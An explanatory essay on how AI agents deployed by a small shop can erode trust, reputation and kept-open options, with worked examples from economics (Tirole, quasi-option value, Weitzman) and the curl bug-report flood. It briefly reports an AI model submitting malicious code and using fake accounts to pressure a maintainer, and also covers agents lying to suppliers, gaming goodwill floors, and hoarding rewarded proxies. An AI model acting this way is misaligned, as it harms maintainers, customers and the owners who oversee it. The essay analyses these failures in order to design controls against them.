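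Experiments on other subjects still find the asymmetry. In *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, Liang (2026) randomly assigned 1,973 people in China to read one of two news stories about cooking oil, or no story. One story was about a street seller who changed the oil every day, and the other was about a restaurant manager who hadn't changed it for a long time. The good story raised trust in people generally by 0.23 standard deviations, and the bad one lowered it by 0.43. If such effects add up, it takes about two good stories to offset a bad one. Liang measured trust right after people read a single story, so the experiment can't show how long either effect lasts.

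A loss of trust can also affect people who did nothing to cause it. Texas McCombs' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* reports that, in 21 studies with nearly 12,000 participants, one good or bad experience changed how much people trusted a different person afterwards, and bad experiences had the larger effect.

These results suggest that an owner should worry most about people who have not yet formed an opinion of the business, such as new customers, a newly appointed inspector or a supplier quoting for the first time. A regular who likes the shop will probably blame a wrong order on bad luck. That loyalty also makes regulars a poor early warning, because they may excuse the agent's mistakes for months.

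### Reputations that many firms share

If people carry distrust from one person to the next, firms that resemble each other share a reputation that none of them owns. The economist Jean Tirole gave the standard account in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), first circulated as Tirole (1993). In his account, outsiders see an individual's record imperfectly, so they judge a stranger partly by what they know of the individual and partly by how others in the group have behaved. If they saw the record perfectly, they would have no need to consider the group, and if they couldn't see it at all, nobody would have a reason to behave well.

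In Tirole's model, a buyer can give a worker an important job or a minor one. The important job might be worth 10 to the buyer if the worker is honest and −2 if the worker cheats, while the minor job is worth 6 if the worker is honest and 4 if the worker cheats. The buyer will then offer the important job only if the chance of honesty is above 60%. Some workers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest do whatever benefits them most. As long as most of the group behaves well, buyers offer important jobs, and workers have a reason to keep a clean record.

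Now suppose that for a single period cheating pays unusually well, and all the opportunists cheat. Tirole shows how the damage can become permanent:

1. Those who cheated have stained records, so honesty no longer pays for them and they keep cheating.
2. Buyers can't reliably tell newcomers from these workers, so they offer newcomers only minor jobs too.
3. Newcomers who expect years of suspicion whatever they do gain little from a clean record, and the opportunists among them also cheat.
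4. By the time the first cheats have retired, the newcomers have given buyers fresh reason for suspicion.

A one-period crackdown doesn't undo this, because honesty has to last for some minimum time before buyers notice. Tirole presents the result as an example and does not claim that bad reputations are always harder to change than good ones.

The maintainers of open-source software have recently had to judge a great many strangers at once. curl, a program for transferring data, has billions of installations and a security team of seven. The project used to pay a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a real security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that checking one report takes from hours to several days and usually occupies several of the team. A chatbot can produce a frightening but false report in seconds (Hackaday,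 *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop*, 2026).

By the time curl ended its bug bounty, fewer than one report in twenty was valid, according to Stenberg in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. The team had first tried to judge reporters individually. The Linux news site LWN reports that curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying all reporters, including honest researchers. It said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

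The maintainers' burden kept growing even after the false reports dried up. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported in April that 15–16% of reports were now real vulnerabilities, as good a rate as before AI, but that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By May, more than one report was arriving each day, according to a post quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026). If three people spend two hours each on a report, seven reports a week add up to a full-time job, and only about one of the seven is a real vulnerability. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described similar floods, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

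In October curl withdrew another privilege by requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. It had always accepted private reports so that it could fix flaws before attackers heard of them, but its maintainers are now close to their limit (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Two weeks later, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them minor (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). curl had signed up for the scan, and Stenberg thought others would have found the same flaws anyway.

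It was mostly people using AI tools who wore out curl's maintainers, and few of the cases involve an agent acting alone. An autonomous agent can do worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no harm.

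curl fits only part of Tirole's model. Strangers did suffer for what earlier strangers had done, but the vicious circle did not take hold, and the quality of reports recovered within months. Stenberg credits better tools, because other projects saw the same change. It probably also helped that the team could check each report on its merits, however slowly, without relying on the sender's record.

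The case also shows that honest work can use up a shared asset. An owner might score a security agent on the number of real flaws it reports. Every accurate report would raise the score, which would not account for the evenings maintainers spend handling the reports.

### Whose reputation an agent spends

When a shop's agent lies to a wholesaler, the wholesaler remembers the shop. It may also become warier of the company that developed the model and of every buyer whose emails look machine-written, so the shop's owner bears only part of the loss. Suppose a lie saves the shop $50 but makes wholesalers across the trade more suspicious, which costs 1,000 buyers a total of $500, spread evenly. The shop's share is 50 cents, so an owner who measures only the shop's own standing will miss almost all of the loss.

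The agent itself loses nothing, and Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argued in May that this makes reputation the wrong tool for governing language-model agents. In their account, reputation works as a loop. Others observe a party's behaviour and add it to a record. The record decides who will deal with that party next, and the prospect of losing business improves its behaviour. They list eight things that the loop needs:

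- an identity that lasts
- past behaviour that predicts future behaviour
- repeated dealings
- memory on both sides
- behaviour that others can observe
- a party that minds being punished
- new identities that are costly to obtain
- onlookers who learn from the punishment of others

Hu and colleagues argue that agents fail these conditions because of how people build them. An operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or stored memory while keeping the name, so a good record may belong to a configuration that no longer exists. A prompt can change the agent's manner completely. A customer's complaint does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training, and an operator can erase any notes. Anyone can also start a fresh copy at almost no cost, which makes a bad name easy to drop. Hu and colleagues conclude that a rating for an agent is worse than no rating, since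 it encourages people to rely on a record that may mean nothing.

Hu and colleagues accept that the principal bears the loss and can act on it in today's services, where an identifiable operator can be made to pay. They think this will become less true as agents delegate to other agents and the human at the end of the chain takes the blame for things they could neither see nor control. They expect that some agents will eventually have no principal.

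The reply works for the shop, which has a name that would be expensive to replace, deals with the same suppliers every month and loses money when they leave. The shop therefore meets the conditions that its agent does not. As in Kreps's solution, the firm holds the reputation instead of whoever runs it. Tirole makes a similar point about cars. Buyers don't know who assembled theirs and judge only the brand, but workers still take care because the manufacturer can see their individual records and dismiss them. An owner can likewise read an agent's messages, which outsiders can't, and replace the agent.

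But the correction works only if the owner learns of the loss in time and can trace it to the agent. At Wells Fargo, the principal did eventually suffer the consequences of its lost reputation, but up to fourteen years late.

Part of Hu and colleagues' argument applies even to a shop with a careful owner, because when the shop switches to a new model, its suppliers still trust it based on their dealings with the old one. The Vending-Bench results showed how much honesty can change between versions. Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory resets its reputation. A shop can do a rough version of this itself by reading as many messages from the new model in its first weeks as it would from a new employee.

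Their objection is strongest where the principal can abandon its identity. A person who sends false reports to curl from a throwaway account has no reputation to lose, and neither does the agent that wrote them. Hu and colleagues concede that a large enough deposit could make throwaway identities unprofitable, but they regard that as economic regulation that would no longer depend on reputation.

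## Valuing options that are kept open

A supplier who has lost confidence in the shop usually shows it, for example by replying more slowly or asking for a deposit. There is often no such sign when the agent closes off a choice the shop might have wanted next year, so the owner has to estimate that loss beforehand by considering what might happen.

Keeping an option open looks like waste in the quarterly figures. Buying from a second supplier means smaller orders from the first and a lost volume discount. A courier contract that the shop can leave at a month's notice costs more per parcel than a three-year one. Storing the archive of old emails costs money. If the agent declines to promise a customer delivery by Christmas Eve, it may lose the sale. These costs are immediate, but the benefit comes only if circumstances change, which may happen after the scoring period or never. An agent scored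 on quarterly profit therefore has a reason to drop the second supplier, the flexible contract and the archive, and to make the promise.

### Deciding after learning

Two articles from 1974 explain what such figures leave out. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines when it makes sense to develop land that nobody can restore. Its example was a redwood forest that the authorities could open to loggers or keep for recreation, according to *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008). *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road through the public forests around Paris.

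In both cases, the authorities don't yet know how much the forest will be worth to people in future. They can still fell it later, once they know more, but they can't restore it if they fell it now. Planners who replace the uncertain future value with its average overlook this difference and take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts made this mistake.

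*Quasi-option value* is the gain from being able to decide after learning instead of before. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea of option value that depends on how much people dislike risk.

Suppose that keeping a second supplier costs the shop $10,000 a year. There is a 30% chance that the main supplier will close its factory, and the shop will know by January. If the factory closes, the second supplier will be worth $50,000 next year. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. If the agent drops the second supplier now, the shop can't get it back in time. We ignore interest to keep the calculation short.

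Someone who ignores learning takes the average value of the supplier next year, 0.3 × 50 = 15, and decides about both years today:

−10 + (15 − 10) = −5

Dropping the supplier yields 0, so this person drops it. Someone who will decide after learning pays 10 this year and then waits for the news. If the factory closes, keeping the second supplier brings in 50 − 10 = 40. If it stays open, the shop drops the second supplier and pays nothing more:

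−10 + 0.3 × 40 = +2

This person keeps the supplier. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two results, 2 − (−5) = 7. All of it comes from the seven cases in ten where the shop can stop paying and save 10.

Ignoring learning leads to the wrong decision when the chance of a closure is between 25% and 40%. Below 25%, the shop should drop the supplier anyway, and above 40%, even a calculation that ignores learning favors keeping the supplier.

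The table keeps the average value at 15 and changes only how it is spread out.

| What the supplier will be worth next year | Result ignoring learning | Result deciding after learning | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 for certain | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 30, with probability 0.5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 50, with probability 0.3 | −5 | +2 | 7 |
| 150, with probability 0.1 | −5 | +4 | 9 |

The most valuable option in the table is also the one that the shop is least likely to use. Nine times out of ten, the shop will spend 10 to keep the option open and never use it. Judging an agent by how each such decision turned out will therefore favour an agent that drops every option. An agent that drops twenty suppliers like the one in the example saves the shop 200 this year but costs it 240 on average next year.

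### Using the number without counting it twice

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the 7 as a "shadow tax" on the irreversible step. If the owner charges the agent 7 for dropping the supplier, the cruder calculation compares −5 for keeping with −7 for dropping, and correctly shows that keeping is better.

The shop should not always wait, even though quasi-option value is never negative. If keeping the supplier cost 15 a year, the quasi-option value would rise to 10.5, but the shop should still drop the supplier because the expected result of keeping it, even with learning, would be −15 + 0.3 × 35 = −4.5.

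Economists also use a second measure, from the study of business investment, that is easy to confuse with the first. It is the value of the best plan with learning minus the value of the best plan for someone who must choose now or never. For the supplier, that is 2 − 0 = 2. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the two measures often differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. The OECD's manual for governments, *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, even uses the name quasi-option value for the smaller figure.

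The shop is better off by 2 because its owner took learning into account. The 7 corrects a calculation that left learning out, so adding it to the +2 would count the same gain twice. Fisher and Hanemann make much the same point when they agree that quasi-option value is an output of a proper analysis, not an input to it.

It is unclear how often the correction changes a real decision. The OECD manual found few estimates. In one, for forests in Costa Rica, quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In another, 158 people surveyed about cleaning up a lake in Iowa valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay on average for the clean-up. An owner should probably put more effort into estimating the inputs, such as the chance that the main supplier closes, than into the formula.

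People seem to respond to the logic when someone explains it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong laboratory support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information before a later choice will commit less now.

### Why an irreversible step should clear a higher bar

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compare a chance to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. A company that invests uses up its option, so the option's value is part of the cost of investing, but the usual calculation omits it. The field that grew out of this comparison is called real options.

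*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reworks an example from the book. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the company builds now, it pays 1,600 and earns 200 this year. It can expect an average of 200 in every later year, and that later income is worth 2,000 today. The expected profit is 600, so under the usual rule it should build. If the company waits, it builds only if the price rises to 300. In that case, the later income is worth 3,000 today and the delayed cost is equivalent to 1,455 today. The price has a one-in-two chance of rising, so waiting is worth 773.

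Building the factory now would be a mistake, even though it is profitable on average. The factory is expected to bring in 2,200, but building it immediately is right only if it costs less than about 1,283. In this example, an irreversible investment therefore has to return about 1.7 times its cost, while under the usual rule anything above 1.0 would be enough.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what raises or lowers the bar.

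| Assumption | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 600 | 773 |
| Next year's price will be 400 or 0 | 600 | 1,273 |
| Next year's price will be 250 or 150 | 600 | 545 |
| The company can resell the factory next year for the full 1,600 | 827 | 773 |
| Widgets sell for 400 this year, with later prices unchanged | 800 | 773 |

More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, but only if the news could change the decision. At 250 or 150 the factory pays for itself either way, so the company would learn nothing useful and would lose a year. A good resale price makes building now more attractive because the company could reverse the decision. In this example, building now is the better choice only if the company could get back at least 1,480 of its 1,600. High income in the first year also favors building now, because the company gives up that income by waiting.

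An agent at the shop makes the same kind of decision when it signs a three-year exclusive contract with a courier. Like the factory's expected profit, the discount has to be more than just positive to justify committing. The agent should require a larger discount if courier prices are unsettled, if leaving early carries a large fee, or if the shop will soon see how the courier handles Christmas.

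### When the owner doesn't know what they will want

Owners can be unsure of their own future wishes as well as of facts such as a price or a factory closure. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later, much as a diner chooses a restaurant before choosing a meal. A diner who knows they will want fish gains nothing from a restaurant that also serves steak, but one who isn't sure may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only fish or only steak.

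Kreps showed, roughly, that people with such preferences act as if they were averaging over their own possible future tastes:

value of a set = average, over possible future tastes, of the best item in the set for that taste

Suppose the shop's owner will decide next year whether to compete on speed or on price, and thinks each equally likely. A fast courier would be worth 10 under the speed plan and 3 under the price plan. A cheap courier would be worth 4 under the speed plan and 8 under the price plan. The fast courier alone is worth 6.5 on average and the cheap one 6, but having both is worth (10 + 8)/2 = 9. Keeping the cheap courier as well as the fast one is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.5.

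An agent working from this year's instructions can't make this calculation, because the instructions cover only what the owner wants now. If the owner has told it to keep delivery costs down, the agent will see no reason to keep the fast courier's account open.

A smaller set of options is sometimes better, though. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer to be bound, like a smoker who wants no cigarettes in the house. Businesses also have reason to bind themselves because other people rely on their commitments. For example, a supplier may refuse to buy special equipment if the shop insists on being free to leave. Keeping that option open then conflicts with the trust that makes the relationship profitable.

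### When keeping an option is a mistake

Holding an option costs more the longer the owner waits for news. If the shop had to pay for the second supplier for two years before learning whether the factory would close, the option's net value would fall from +2 to −8. A third supplier who could help only in the same emergency would cost another 10 a year and add no value. An agent told to keep every option open would therefore overspend.

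Waiting is also pointless if the only way to learn more is to act. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast. Nobody can be certain how much is there without drilling, so the uncertainty is a reason to drill some exploratory wells. They thought such cases were less common than critics suggested, because biologists can study a forest without anybody felling it. Businesses probably meet them more often, since it is hard to find out how a courier treats parcels without sending some. A business then has to work out how small a step would still be informative. The shop may learn nearly as much from giving a new courier a twentieth of its parcels for two months as from signing the exclusive contract.

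Waiting is worth less when a rival could take the opportunity first. The widget company earns 773 by waiting only if the opportunity still exists next year. If there is more than about a 22% chance that a competitor builds first and takes the whole market, building now is better. Real-options researchers have used game theory to study such races, but the 2015 paper reports that quasi-option value has theoretical difficulties when firms compete.

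Sometimes both choices are irreversible. Sunstein points out that cutting greenhouse gas emissions also means spending money nobody can get back, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle which course is cautious. The shop has the same problem with its archive, because it can't restore deleted emails without a backup or recall customers' details once a thief has published them. The argument for keeping options open therefore gives no general reason to keep personal data, and the shop must delete a customer's data where the customer has a right to deletion.

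None of these calculations can include a use that nobody has thought of. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) describes a wild relative of corn that botanists found in a remote part of Mexico where development was planned. Unlike farmed corn, it grows back every year. A successful hybrid might have saved American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and ploughing, by a calculation that Fisher and Krutilla call highly conjectural. Anyone valuing the land a few years earlier would have put that benefit at zero.

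The shop's old emails, for example, now help the owner measure trust, though nobody kept them for that purpose. They show how quickly suppliers used to reply, which the owner needs as a baseline for judging the agent. An owner can allow for unforeseen uses like this by keeping things that are cheap and harmless to keep, but can't honestly put a figure on what those uses will be worth.

### Tagging actions by reversibility and by what the owner will learn

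An owner can't work through a decision tree for every email an agent sends. It is more practical to sort the agent's types of action in advance, starting from the list of its permissions:

1. Estimate what it would cost to undo the action, in money and time. Reversibility is a matter of degree, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* stresses, and an effect may either fade on its own or need somebody to reverse it. If undoing costs little compared with the gain, let the agent act and keep a record.
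2. For the rest, write down what the owner will know later that nobody knows now, and by what date. If no likely answer would change the decision, there is nothing to wait for, and the owner should decide now.
3. Estimate what waiting until that date would cost, including the chance of losing the opportunity.
4. Look for a smaller step that would bring the same information, such as a trial order or a shorter contract.
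5. If there isn't one, commit only when waiting costs more than the information is worth. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived this rule for companies deciding when to invest.

The table does this for some of the shop's actions. The entries are judgements, and another shop's would differ.

| Action | Cost of undoing it | What the shop will know later | Cost of waiting | Instruction to the agent |
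|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a month's packaging | Small; the shop will use it anyway | Nothing that matters | Parcels go out late | Act and record |
| Drop the second supplier | Months without a replacement | Whether the main supplier's factory closes, by January | 10 | Keep until January, then ask |
| Sign a three-year courier contract | A large exit fee | How the courier handles Christmas, by mid-January | One quarter's discount | Ask for a three-month trial |
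| Guarantee a supplier a minimum order | Payment for unwanted goods, or a broken promise | Whether the spring range sells, by May | The supplier may not buy the equipment | Ask the owner |
| Delete old emails | Impossible without a backup | Possible uses, with no date | Storage, and the risk of a leak | Ask the owner, unless a customer has a right to deletion |

The agent shouldn't assign the tags itself if its score improves when it acts quickly, because it would then gain by calling an action reversible. Somebody with no stake in the score should assign them, and the agent should ask before taking any type of action that isn't on the list. The tags can also be used for stronger measures, such as banning a step outright or adding a penalty to the agent's objective for closing off options.

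Tags on single actions miss losses that build up gradually. An agent could move 5% of the shop's orders away from the second supplier each month. It could reverse any one of these changes the next day, but after a year the supplier may have closed the account. The owner should therefore also set a minimum for the total orders placed with that supplier, such as one a quarter.

Each option the agent keeps needs a date when someone decides whether to continue paying for it. For the second supplier, that date is in January. If the main supplier's factory is staying open, the agent should drop the second supplier and save the 10.

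## Choosing between a price, a floor and a ban

Once an owner knows which actions can run down an asset, and roughly what the asset is worth, there are five ways to protect it:

- a *price*: the agent's score includes any change in the stock, valued at its shadow price
- a *floor*: the agent may not let the stock fall below a set level
- a *budget*: the agent may use up only a set amount in each period
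- *approval*: the agent must ask a person before it acts
- a *ban*: the agent may never take the action

The refund agent example shows how a price, a floor and a ban differ. A real shop should simply ban the agent from refusing valid refunds, but the same arithmetic applies to things the shop is free to withhold, such as quick replies.

### The same agent under each rule

As before, refusing refunds for a quarter earns the agent 8 (in thousands of dollars) and uses up 0.03 of goodwill. At the right price of 833 per unit of goodwill, refusing scores 8 − 25 = −17, so an agent scored each quarter pays the refunds. At one-fourth of that price, the lost goodwill counts for only 6.25, so refusing scores +1.75 and the agent refuses every quarter.

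The price doesn't have to be exact. Any price above 8/0.03, or about 267, stops the refusals, so the owner could underestimate goodwill by a factor of three and lose nothing. A price of 260, however, gives no protection.

With a floor of 0.95, the agent may refuse refunds in the first quarter, because that takes goodwill from 1.00 to 0.97. Refusing again in the next quarter would take it to 0.943, so the agent has to pay and wait for goodwill to recover. An agent that can refuse some requests and pay others will do better by running goodwill down to 0.95 and then refusing a sixth of all valid requests, which uses up exactly as much goodwill as comes back each quarter. The agent gains about $1,300 a quarter this way, and the shop loses $5,000 a quarter in sales. An owner who sets a floor should therefore expect goodwill to end up near it.

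A budget limits how fast the agent spends the stock but not how low the stock can go. If the agent may refuse refunds for one quarter each year, goodwill eventually moves between 0.91 and 0.94.

| Protection | What the agent ends up doing | Goodwill in the long run | Profit per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a price of 208 | Refuses every valid request | 0.70 | 78 |
| Price of 833 | Pays | 1.00 | 100 |
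| Floor of 0.95 | Refuses a sixth of valid requests | 0.95 | 96.3 |
| Budget of one quarter a year | Refuses everything for one quarter in four | 0.91–0.94 | 94.5 on average |
| Ban | Pays | 1.00 | 100 |

The budget does worse still if goodwill recovers more slowly than the owner thinks. If only a twentieth of the gap closes each quarter, the same budget lets goodwill fall to 0.84. Catch quotas in fisheries have the same problem. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report a finding by the economist Martin Weitzman that a tax on the catch works better than a quota when regulators are unsure how fast a fish stock recovers. Unlike a quota, a tax can be set to ensure that enough fish remain.

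Agents that share a budget can also overspend it together. *EAIR* (2026) describes a simulation in which customer-service agents shared a cap of $40 a quarter on payments, and each agent could approve up to $20 alone. The total exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, several agents had made payments that were each within the rules. The owner needs a single running total for all the agents, and the payment system should stop paying when the total reaches the cap.

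If unspent budget expires, the agent has a reason to use it up in the last week of the quarter. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* suggests letting polluters carry over unused permits when the pollutant accumulates, and goodwill accumulates similarly. The same paper finds that trading permits between two goods is never the best option when their benefits are independent or reinforce each other. The shop therefore shouldn't let its agent make up for a damaged supplier relationship by treating customers especially well.

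### When to set a price and when to set a limit

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked when a planner should set a price, such as a pollution tax, and when a fixed quantity, such as an emission standard. A planner who knows all the costs and benefits can get the same result either way, so the choice matters only when the planner is unsure of them.

Suppose the shop's owner wants the agent to pass difficult customers to human staff. The agent can see how busy the staff are, and the owner can't. If the owner sets a price on goodwill, the agent will pass on fewer customers on busy days and more on quiet days. If the owner sets a fixed number, the agent can't adjust. Weitzman's formula shows whether the adjustment is worth having:

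advantage of a price = s² × (c − b) / (2 × c²)

Here s is the typical size of the owner's error about the cost of one more handover. Each handover raises the cost of the next by c and lowers its benefit by b. With s = $2 and c = $1, a price is better by $1.60 a day if each handover does almost as much good as the one before (b = $0.20). If the benefit falls off steeply (b = $4), a fixed number of handovers is better by $6 a day.

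The benefit falls off steeply when much depends on reaching a particular level. Weitzman's examples include the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. A planner who only offered a price per flight might get too few planes. For a shop, the critical level might be the complaint rate at which an online marketplace suspends a seller.

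Prices also do badly when c is close to zero, because a small error in the price then causes a very large change in behaviour. At the shop, for example, each refused refund earns the agent about as much as the last one, so it refuses every refund at a price of 260 and none at 270. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can.

The difficulty of measurement alone can decide the choice. Weitzman points out that setting a quantity has a large advantage over setting a price when it is easy to check whether somebody has reached a level but hard to measure how far they are from it. An owner can easily check whether the agent filed a report to the regulator on time, but can hardly put a number on the regulator's confidence. Companies seem to prefer quantities in practice. Weitzman noted that they almost never use internal prices to direct their own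 departments, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it and gone back to ordinary planning.

### A minimum worth keeping

Sometimes the owner can't estimate the benefit at all. Conservation economists face this with endangered species, since nobody knows what a species will be worth in a hundred years, and extinction can't be reversed. According to *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation* (Vaughn, 1997), the economist proposed a rule for such cases in a 1952 book. The rule, called the *safe minimum standard*, is to keep enough of the species for it to survive, unless the cost is unacceptably large.

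Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, applied the rule to the California condor, of which about 50 remained. Bishop put the cost of saving it at no more than about $3 million a year, mostly for oil that companies would have to leave in the ground. That was perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. Bishop didn't try to estimate what the condor was worth, because the rule requires only the cost of keeping the bird and somebody's decision about whether that cost is too high.

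The original argument for the safe minimum standard came from game theory. Society should choose the course whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and losing a species might turn out to be very bad. Bishop saw that this goes too far. If the largest possible loss were $300 million, society would have to pay $299,999,999 to avoid it, however unlikely the loss was. Bishop instead compared the standard to fire insurance, which people buy unless it costs too much. Ready and Bishop later gave up the game-theory argument in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, because two equally plausible versions of the game give opposite answers.

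The standard is therefore a sensible but unproven rule of thumb, and its weak point is the phrase "unacceptably large". *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) treats how large is unacceptable as a question of fairness between generations, which economists can't answer for society. A business owner can at least write down a number. For the shop's second supplier, the owner might tell the agent to place one order a quarter, but to ask first if that would cost more than $15,000 a year. As with the reversibility tags, the agent shouldn't decide for itself what is acceptable.

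Bishop also reports Ciriacy-Wantrup's view that the minimum is usually cheap to maintain if people act before the situation is desperate. This is probably true of suppliers too, because a small regular order costs much less than persuading a company to reopen an account it has closed.

The table applies these ideas to the shop. The entries are judgements.

| Asset or action | Protection | Reason |
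|---|---|---|
| Reply times; vouchers for late parcels | Price | Small, frequent decisions, and the agent knows the details better than the owner |
| Complaint rate on an online marketplace | Floor, with a safety margin | The marketplace suspends sellers at a fixed level |
| Account with the second supplier | Floor of one order a quarter | Cheap to keep, slow to rebuild, hard to value |
| End-of-quarter discounts | Budget shared by all the agents | Easy to count |
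| Three-year contracts | Approval | Rare, large and expensive to undo |
| Refusing valid refunds; lying to suppliers | Ban | No amount is acceptable |

Approval would protect refunds as well as a ban does, but it takes the owner's time. If the shop gets 400 refund requests a quarter and each takes five minutes to check, the owner would spend 33 hours a quarter on them. Checking one courier contract might take an afternoon.

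### Leaving room for error

The shop can't read goodwill directly. Suppose it estimates goodwill from the share of customers who stay, normally 80%. A sample of 625 customers then gives a reading with a standard error of about 0.02, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. For the owner to be 95% confident that goodwill is really above 0.95, the reading has to be at least

0.95 + 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.983

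The agent should use this higher operating floor, which rules out even the first quarter of refusals. However, the margin also causes false alarms. A shop whose goodwill is really 1.00 will get a reading below 0.983 about one time in five, and the agent will then hold back unnecessarily. With 2,500 customers, the standard error halves to 0.01, the operating floor drops to 0.966 and these false alarms almost disappear.

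Readings also arrive late. After one quarter of refusals, goodwill is at 0.97, above a floor of 0.95, but if the agent refuses refunds again, it will fall to 0.943 before the next reading. The owner should therefore use the latest reading to forecast goodwill after the agent's next action, and apply the floor to that forecast.

### How software learns to respect a limit

Developers can also build a limit into an agent's training. The usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step is a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, each step also has a cost, and the agent has to solve this problem:

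maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit

A common way to solve it is to turn the limit into a price, called a multiplier, and to keep adjusting the price:

adjusted score = reward − multiplier × (cost − limit)

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (cost − limit), but never below zero

The multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. At the shop, suppose the limit applies to the goodwill that refusals use up in a quarter and is set at 0.005, which keeps goodwill at 0.95 on average. The multiplier starts at 0 with a step size of 2,000. At first the agent refuses everything, which uses up 0.03 and exceeds the limit by 0.025, so the multiplier rises by 50 each round. When it reaches 300, the agent starts paying, because refusing is worth 8 but now carries a penalty of 9. The multiplier then falls by 10 each round until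 it reaches 260 and the agent refuses again. From then on, the agent refuses in one round out of six, which meets the limit on average.

The multiplier stays around 267. This is the limit's shadow price, the amount the agent's reward would rise if the limit were one unit looser. The owner can compare it with the shadow price of goodwill, which is 833 here. The agent gains about 267 by using up a unit of goodwill worth 833 to the shop, so the limit is too loose. If the multiplier settled above 833, the limit would be too strict.

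This method limits only the average, so a plan can meet the limit and still risk ruin. Suppose one plan always leaves goodwill at 0.95, while another has a 5% chance each year of destroying it and otherwise leaves it at 1.00. Both average 0.95, so both meet the limit, but the second has a 23% chance of ruining the shop within five years. Where a single loss could end the business or an important relationship, the owner should limit the chance of falling below the floor, or have software check every action against it.

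### Rewarding trust as if it were the goal

An owner who values trust may want to reward the agent for it directly, with points for every quarter in which suppliers or customers are happy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. Trust is valuable because of what it leads to, and an agent that earns points for the trust itself may hoard it and never use it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) makes a similar distinction with chess, where a player cares about keeping the queen only because it helps to win.

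A supplier relationship can illustrate the three situations in the example from Marklund and colleagues' paper. Suppose a wholesaler who trusts a shop will rush it extra stock when asked, a favour worth 40. Staying on good terms costs the shop 1 a quarter. Asking for the favour uses up the trust, which takes ten quarters on average to rebuild. If the shop asks whenever it can, a full cycle lasts twelve quarters and brings in 40 − 1 = 39, or 3.25 a quarter. If it never asks, it loses 1 a quarter forever.

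Now the owner gives the agent a bonus of 5 for every quarter in which the wholesaler trusts the shop.

| Average per quarter | Agent asks, then rebuilds | Agent never asks |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner really gains | 3.25 | −1 |
| Score with a bonus of 5 for each quarter of trust | 3.67 | 4 |
| Score that counts only changes in trust | 3.25 | −1 |

The bonus is only an eighth of what the favour is worth, yet it makes the worst plan score best. Marklund and colleagues proved that, in their three-situation example, even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect if the final reward is large and hard to reach again. They say this is likely when the agent can't return often to the situation that gives the final reward but can stay as long as it likes in one that only leads there. Their proof covers only this example, though they expect the problem to be much more common.

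They also describe a real case in which researchers trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from people's judgements of short clips. The player has to use a ladder to get to a key. The agent learned to go to the top of the ladder and stay there, evidently because people liked clips of the character climbing.

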